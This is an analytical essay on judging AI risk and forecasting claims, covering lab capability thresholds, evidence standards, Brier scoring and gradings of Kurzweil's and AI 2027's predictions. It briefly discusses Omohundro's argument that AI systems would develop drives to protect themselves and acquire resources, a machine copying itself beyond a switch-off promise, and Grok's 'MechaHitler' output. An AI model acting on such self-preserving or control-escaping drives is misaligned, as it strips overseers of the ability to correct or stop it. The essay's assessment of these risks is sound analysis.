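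The companies' conflicts of interest affect how much weight each announcement deserves. OpenAI's declaration that Astra had reached the Critical level brought it extra costs and delay, which makes it more credible than a denial would have been, although a reputation for powerful models may also attract customers. Anthropic's conclusion that it hadn't crossed two thresholds suited its interests, so the public needs stronger evidence for it, though it may be correct.

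The people who would suffer most from a mistake in the two companies' own decisions have no formal way to challenge it. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its internal risk teams. They could expose a bad decision, but evaluators who can only publish criticism have less power than a court that can overturn the decision.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement?

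The argument for a fixed threshold is that it is hard to reinterpret under pressure. A company that has spent heavily on a model, and whose competitors are about to release theirs, will be tempted to judge the evidence of danger inconclusive. But if it has promised to stop at a score of 50 and the model scores 53, everybody can see that it has to stop.

That protection is much weaker if the company can rewrite the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes how Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2, which used to be about helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support. Under the new text, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could greatly help a moderately resourced team without replacing a world-leading specialist.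 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists updates to the company's threshold for automated AI research.

Some changes to thresholds are necessary, because a threshold written in 2024 may be meaningless by 2026. A company can make these changes more credible by publishing the old and new wording together, applying both to its next model, and asking an outsider to approve any change that would turn a "yes" into a "no".

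The argument for judgement is that it's hard to game. A developer can train a model for a known benchmark, or stop training just below 10²⁵ operations, but it can't prepare for every question a good investigator might ask. METR's investigators, for example, could look at unreleased models and ask staff how they worked. In their conclusions, they also allowed for the possibility that the index might exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

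But when a company relies on judgement without any fixed test, outsiders have little to hold it to. In a review of a later model's system card, *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz complained that the tests of autonomy no longer distinguished between models and that Anthropic was deciding "on vibes".

It seems best to let a fixed test set the default precautions, and to make it easier for expert judgement to add precautions than to remove them. If the test indicates that a model may be dangerous, the developer takes the precautions. Its own experts can add more at any time, but they need an outsider's agreement to remove any. This will sometimes delay a harmless model, so it makes sense only where missing a danger would do much more harm than a delay.

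### What evidence to demand

The evidence an assessor should demand depends on the kind of claim and on what would happen if she wrongly accepted it.

| Claim | A mistake is cheap to reverse | A mistake is expensive, but people can correct it | Nobody can undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system reaches a certain score | The developer's own result | An outsider's result on hidden questions | The same, plus evidence that the score predicts behaviour in use |
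| The system has a useful ability | One demonstration | Repeated success in ordinary working conditions | The same, plus a backup that works if the system fails |
| The system lacks a dangerous ability | Failure on one easier test | Failure on several easier tests, with skilled testers trying to make it succeed | The same from outside testers, plus safeguards that would hold if the claim were false |
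| The system will not misbehave | Ordinary tests and monitoring | Outside tests with planted temptations, and drills in stopping it | A safety case that outside critics have attacked, with power to refuse |
| The design will lead to a broad ability | An expert's reasons | Money in stages, with a result that stops the project | No evidence is enough yet, so the decision shouldn't depend on the claim |

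An assessor who can't get the evidence listed in one column can sometimes change the decision so that it belongs in a column further left. At the end of the pilot, the laboratory asks the funder for nine more years of funding. She thinks the design will probably fail, and her experts say they can't predict whether twelve modules would be enough. If she commits to all nine years, a mistake will be very expensive. If she pays for one year and renews only when the next prototype meets its registered prediction, she risks a ninth as much money, assuming each year costs the same.

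She can't divide up the switch-off promise in this way once the machine can copy itself or do permanent damage. Until then, she can keep it off the internet and give it only work that people can undo. Before she lifts those limits, she should demand the evidence in the right-hand column, and someone who doesn't work for the laboratory should decide whether it is good enough.

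## Scoring predictions once the evidence is in

If the funder renews the laboratory's funding each year, she can use that year's successful and failed predictions to decide how far to trust the next ones from the laboratory and from her own experts. Counting successes isn't enough, because a forecaster who was 55% sure of a correct prediction would get the same credit as one who was 99% sure.

### A score for stated probabilities

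The usual solution is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone stated and what happened:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81, and someone who gives it 60% scores 0.36. If the event does happen, the first person scores 0.01 and the second scores 0.16. Anyone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

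A real example comes from *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts with verdicts. Aidan McLau thought it 60% likely that during 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. None did, so he scores 0.36.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance can expect a score of 0.24 if she reports 60%, and 0.33 if she reports 90% to sound confident.

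One question can't show which answer was wiser, though. Suppose two people forecast a series of independent events that each have a 60% chance of happening. One always says 60% and the other 90%. After one question, the overconfident forecaster has the better score 60% of the time. She still leads 17% of the time after ten questions, and about 1% of the time after fifty.

An average score also depends on how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones, not only on her calibration, which is the match between her stated confidence and how often she is right. Suppose that 21 of 70 events happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.21. Another says 80% for 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and 10% for the other 50, of which five happen. She is equally well calibrated, but her average is better, at 0.11.

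Forecasts of AGI don't supply enough resolved questions to be scored in these ways. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody has a record of predicting it. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, asking when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

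No such machine existed in 2022, so the first answer scores 0.01. Someone who had said 1% would score 0.0001, and someone who had said 30% would score 0.09. All three scores look good, and a single outcome is very weak evidence about which forecast was best. The later dates won't add much evidence because they concern the same event, so if the machine arrives in 2035, that will resolve both later forecasts.

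### Five famous predictions

Researchers can still learn something from old claims about AI that came without probabilities. Armstrong and colleagues examined five of the best known, and tried to judge each by what people knew when it was made, before looking at how it turned out.

| Claim | Could anyone check it at the time? | How it fared | What the assessors concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal (1955) | Yes, within about a year, though the wording was vague | Very badly | It deserved to be believed, but should have expressed more doubt |
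| Dreyfus's critique (1965) | Partly, by watching the field | Right about the difficulties, wrong about the limits | Very perceptive, and overconfident |
| Searle's Chinese room (1980) | No | Two extracted predictions right, one still open | Even a philosophical argument can yield predictions |
| Kurzweil's predictions (1999) | Not until 2009 | About 42% right | A good model and poor self-assessment |
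| Omohundro's AI drives (2008) | No | Not yet settled by events | A good warning, but not proof of what must happen |

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote the Dartmouth proposal for ten people to study artificial intelligence together for two months in the summer of 1956. They expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. All of these turned out to be much harder than the proposal implied, even though the organisers knew computers as well as anyone at the time and had divided the work sensibly. Armstrong and colleagues think the organisers' main mistake was to assume that they could fully formalise a concept because they understood it informally and could formalise part of it.

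That verdict seems right about the proposal's ambitions, but the organisers literally promised only a "significant advance" on one problem. The conference is famous for starting research in many parts of AI, so a lenient grader could call it a success. The organisers could have prevented this disagreement by saying in 1955 what would count as significant.

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in AI. In *Alchemy and AI*, he predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, following a pattern in which early success led to lofty claims and then disappointment. He also expected computers to have great trouble with ambiguity and context. He was right about all of this. But he also suggested that computers might be close to their limits, and they went on to beat every human at chess. According to Armstrong and colleagues, researchers in 1965 had good reasons to doubt an outsider,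 but they should have considered that he might be partly right and watched to see whether the pattern continued.

Dreyfus's accurate predictions don't show that outsiders predict better than experts. People remember him partly because so much of what he said came true, and nobody has counted the outsiders of 1965 who were wrong and have been forgotten.

John Searle's Chinese room is a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, although he doesn't know the language. Searle argued that nobody in the room understands Chinese, however good the answers are, and that a computer running a program wouldn't understand it either. Like Lucas's argument about Gödel sentences, Searle's puts no limit on what a computer can do. Armstrong and colleagues extracted three predictions from the intuitions behind it:

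- Philosophical progress on the difference between handling symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
- Researchers who credit simple symbol-handling programs with understanding will not succeed with that approach.
- A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than an otherwise equal one that copies only what the mind does.

They marked the first two correct, because the field had moved away from symbol-handling programs, and left the third open. These grades are generous. They wrote the predictions after the old approach had declined, and a claim that something "may help" can hardly be wrong. The decline also doesn't show that philosophy helped anybody. A prediction is a much better test when the person extracting it doesn't know the result.

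Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems of almost any design would develop drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He thought even a machine built only to play chess would develop these drives, because acting on them would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues had no such machine to observe, so they assessed the argument. They considered it nearly certain that such drives could emerge, but the stronger claim that they very likely would emerge needed assumptions that Omohundro hadn't supported. For example, plenty of intelligent people don't seek power or try to become more rational, so intelligence alone doesn't seem to produce these drives. This assessment of the premises was useful, but a critic could have made it in 2008. Scoring the prediction requires observing how real systems behave.

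### Nine volunteers grade Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil's predictions look much easier to score, because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 in detail. Armstrong and colleagues broke the predictions for that year into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them. Each volunteer worked through the statements in random order and graded at least ten. One graded all 172. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

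| Verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

The reported success rate of 42% is the sum of the first two rows, out of 531 verdicts. From the same verdicts, a grader who counted only "true" would report 27%, and one who excluded the verdicts that nobody could classify would report 48%.

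The volunteers had to use judgement because a prediction can have a date and still be vague. Kurzweil predicted, for instance, that people would harvest unused computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers "with human brain hardware capacity". People did lend spare computing time to shared projects in the 2000s, but they disagree about how much computing power matches a brain. A second group of volunteers, on a site called Youtopia, marked 57% of statements false or weakly false, compared with 46% for the first group of nine, though the organisers hadn't blinded or randomised the second exercise.

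Kurzweil also commissioned investigations of his own record. One found 102 of 108 predictions correct (94%), and another found 127 of 147 correct (86%). The totals differ from each other and from 172, so the graders hadn't agreed on what counted as one prediction.

Armstrong and colleagues found 42% impressive, because many of the statements were specific. They took it as support for Kurzweil's model, in which computing keeps improving exponentially, but concluded from his grading of his own predictions that he doesn't make good use of feedback. They therefore recommended trusting his model more than his judgement.

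Kurzweil's 42% is hard to judge without a comparison. It would be a very good result if other engineers writing in 1999 would have got 20% right, and a bad one if they would have got 60%. He also gave no probabilities. If a grader treats every statement as a claim of certainty and leaves out the unclassified verdicts, his average Brier score is 0.52, about twice as bad as answering 50% every time. Treating every statement as certain is a harsh way to read a book about the future. If Kurzweil had marked the statements he was surest of, the volunteers could have checked whether those came true more often.

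### How fast is AI 2027 coming true?

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might develop from 2025 until machines far surpass people at the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who helped write the scenario, says that vague stories are more likely to be true, but detailed ones offer specific hypotheses. A story with fifty independent details, each 90% likely, has only about a 0.5% chance of being entirely right, so nobody would learn much from a verdict that the story as a whole was false.

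*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) measures how fast the world was moving along the path described in the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared. In the scenario, leading companies reached $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so on the simplest calculation this part of the scenario moved at a third of the predicted pace.

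| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The AI Futures Project's overall estimate for 2025 was about 65%. The team averaged the predictions within each category before combining the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The team preferred categories because it was more uncertain about what AI would be able to do with the computing power. That reason is sensible, and it is easier to believe because the method lowered the team's score. But a reader who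 sees only "65%" won't know that another reasonable average gives 84%.

A pace score can also be low because forecasters misjudged the starting point. The scenario's lowest score, 17% of the predicted pace, was for how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. One of the scenario's authors explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had revised its estimate of how large the speed-up had been in early 2025. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes research 1.3 times as fast and expects that figure to reach 1.5 in a year. New evidence then suggests that it was really 1.1 at the start and is 1.3 now. It rose by 0.2, as she predicted, but her pace score is zero because the score measures progress from her original estimate of 1.3.

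Another result depended on which version of the prediction the team graded. The team had published a graph predicting how METR's time horizon would grow, measured at an 80% success rate instead of 50%, but the graph contained an error. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve and 1.04 times as fast as a central curve from the team's model. The team reported both figures, but a grader who has to choose one should use the first, because the published curve is the one readers saw.

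By the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70 to 90% and used about 75% as its working figure. It had also changed its method by dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the predictions about computing power for late 2025, and by splitting the estimate of AI's effect on research into two. Dropping a missed benchmark raises the average, while dropping predictions that were on schedule may lower it. Unless someone applies the old method to the new data, readers can't tell how much of the increase from 65% came from faster progress.

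The team uses the pace to forecast when an AI will be able to replace a leading company's software engineers. A pace of 75% implies mid-2027, and 60% implies early 2028.

The least accurate prediction in the new grading was about a survey measure of how much attention the public pays to AI, which had not changed. The team wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure. A different one may have been better, but forecasters are much more likely to doubt a measure when they did badly on it.

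Speed is also the wrong thing to measure if events take a different path. In the scenario, the Chinese government had brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026. As far as the team knew, this hadn't happened. It might happen later or never, and measuring the average pace can't show which.

The team also graded its descriptions of the AI industry and found most of them on schedule, though it admitted that some were already true when it published them. Others were hard to grade. For example, the scenario said that shocking behaviour by chatbots in real use would be less extreme than in 2023 and 2024, unless users had encouraged it. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had written and partly on its own, and the team couldn't decide how far this counted. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* raised the more serious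 problem that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong, whereas benchmarks and revenue can be graded strictly.

### Does skill on short questions carry over to long ones?

Forecasters have made many precise predictions about AI a year ahead, some too high and others too low. Those surveyed about 2025 predicted a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual best was 81%. They also expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of those problems. The prediction therefore looks much too low, although a score on one set isn't quite comparable to a score on the whole test.

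Sarma and colleagues doubt that a forecaster's success on such questions reveals much about her forecast of AGI. Someone can be well calibrated on whether an AI will score above 90% on a named test next year but badly calibrated on when machines will match human intelligence. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament on threats to human survival, in which practised forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion. Nobody has evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the technology relative to practised forecasters' skill at forecasting.

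The review's argument is stronger than some of its evidence. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and researchers directed and checked the work. The review also repeats the claim that expert predictions about AI were no different from non-expert ones, although Grace had found ten years earlier that this claim came from a misread column.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* helps to explain why questions about the near future have limited value. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect faster progress on benchmarks. But someone can expect human-level AI to take a long time either because she thinks benchmark scores will rise slowly or because she thinks high scores mean little. Next year's scores can count against only the first of these beliefs.

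Two forecasters may both say there is an 80% chance that an AI will pass a hard mathematics test next year, while one thinks that such an AI would be three years away from doing most office jobs and the other thinks thirty. They will get the same Brier score whatever happens, so the score will give a funder no reason to prefer either. The funder should ask them a question on which they disagree, such as whether any company that uses the AI will let it do a whole job without supervision within a year.

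A grader can also check the assumptions behind a long forecast before its date arrives. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a model that compared the computing power used to train AI with estimates for the brain. It put AGI at around 2050. Another comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of the model, which found that Cotra was close on how much developers would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Her estimate came mainly from one study of an easy task, and she had said she was least sure of this part. Graders therefore found the weakest part of the model more than twenty years before 2050, early enough for other forecasters to correct it.

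A good record on short-term questions still suggests that a forecaster follows the evidence and admits what she doesn't know. The funder can consider her reasons more carefully because of it, but shouldn't assume she will be as accurate on long-term questions.

### Rules for fair grading

When the funder and the laboratory write the predictions, they should also agree on how to score them. Five rules would prevent most of the problems in these gradings.

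1. Someone else does the grading. The difference between 42% and 94% for Kurzweil is far too large to ignore. At least two people should grade each prediction separately, without knowing who made it or how confident they were, and publish how often they disagreed. Self-grading can go wrong even when the forecaster is being strict. The author of *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. He decided that the prediction had clearly failed, then found the case more ambiguous than he had assumed.

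2. Nobody changes the criteria after seeing results. This covers the starting values and the method of averaging as well as the thresholds. If a measure turns out to be faulty, the grader reports the score with it and without it. A grader can also say in advance what would change her mind, as the author of *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* did when grading Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts of rapid progress.

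3. The forecaster publishes every prediction, including the misses and the ones that became void. Suppose that ten of her twenty predictions come true. If she voids five of the failures because the tests changed, her success rate rises from 50% to 67%.

4. The criteria define partial credit. The laboratory's prediction about 100 office jobs gives none, so 79 successes count as a failure. If the two sides would rather give half credit for 70 to 79, they can write that down and record the outcome as 0.5. A forecaster who had said 90% would then score 0.16.

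5. The grader compares the forecaster with something simple. Before each year begins, the funder can write down what would happen if last year's trend continued, with a probability for each prediction. If the laboratory's average Brier score over several years is no better than hers, its inside knowledge of the machine hasn't helped it to predict what the machine will do.
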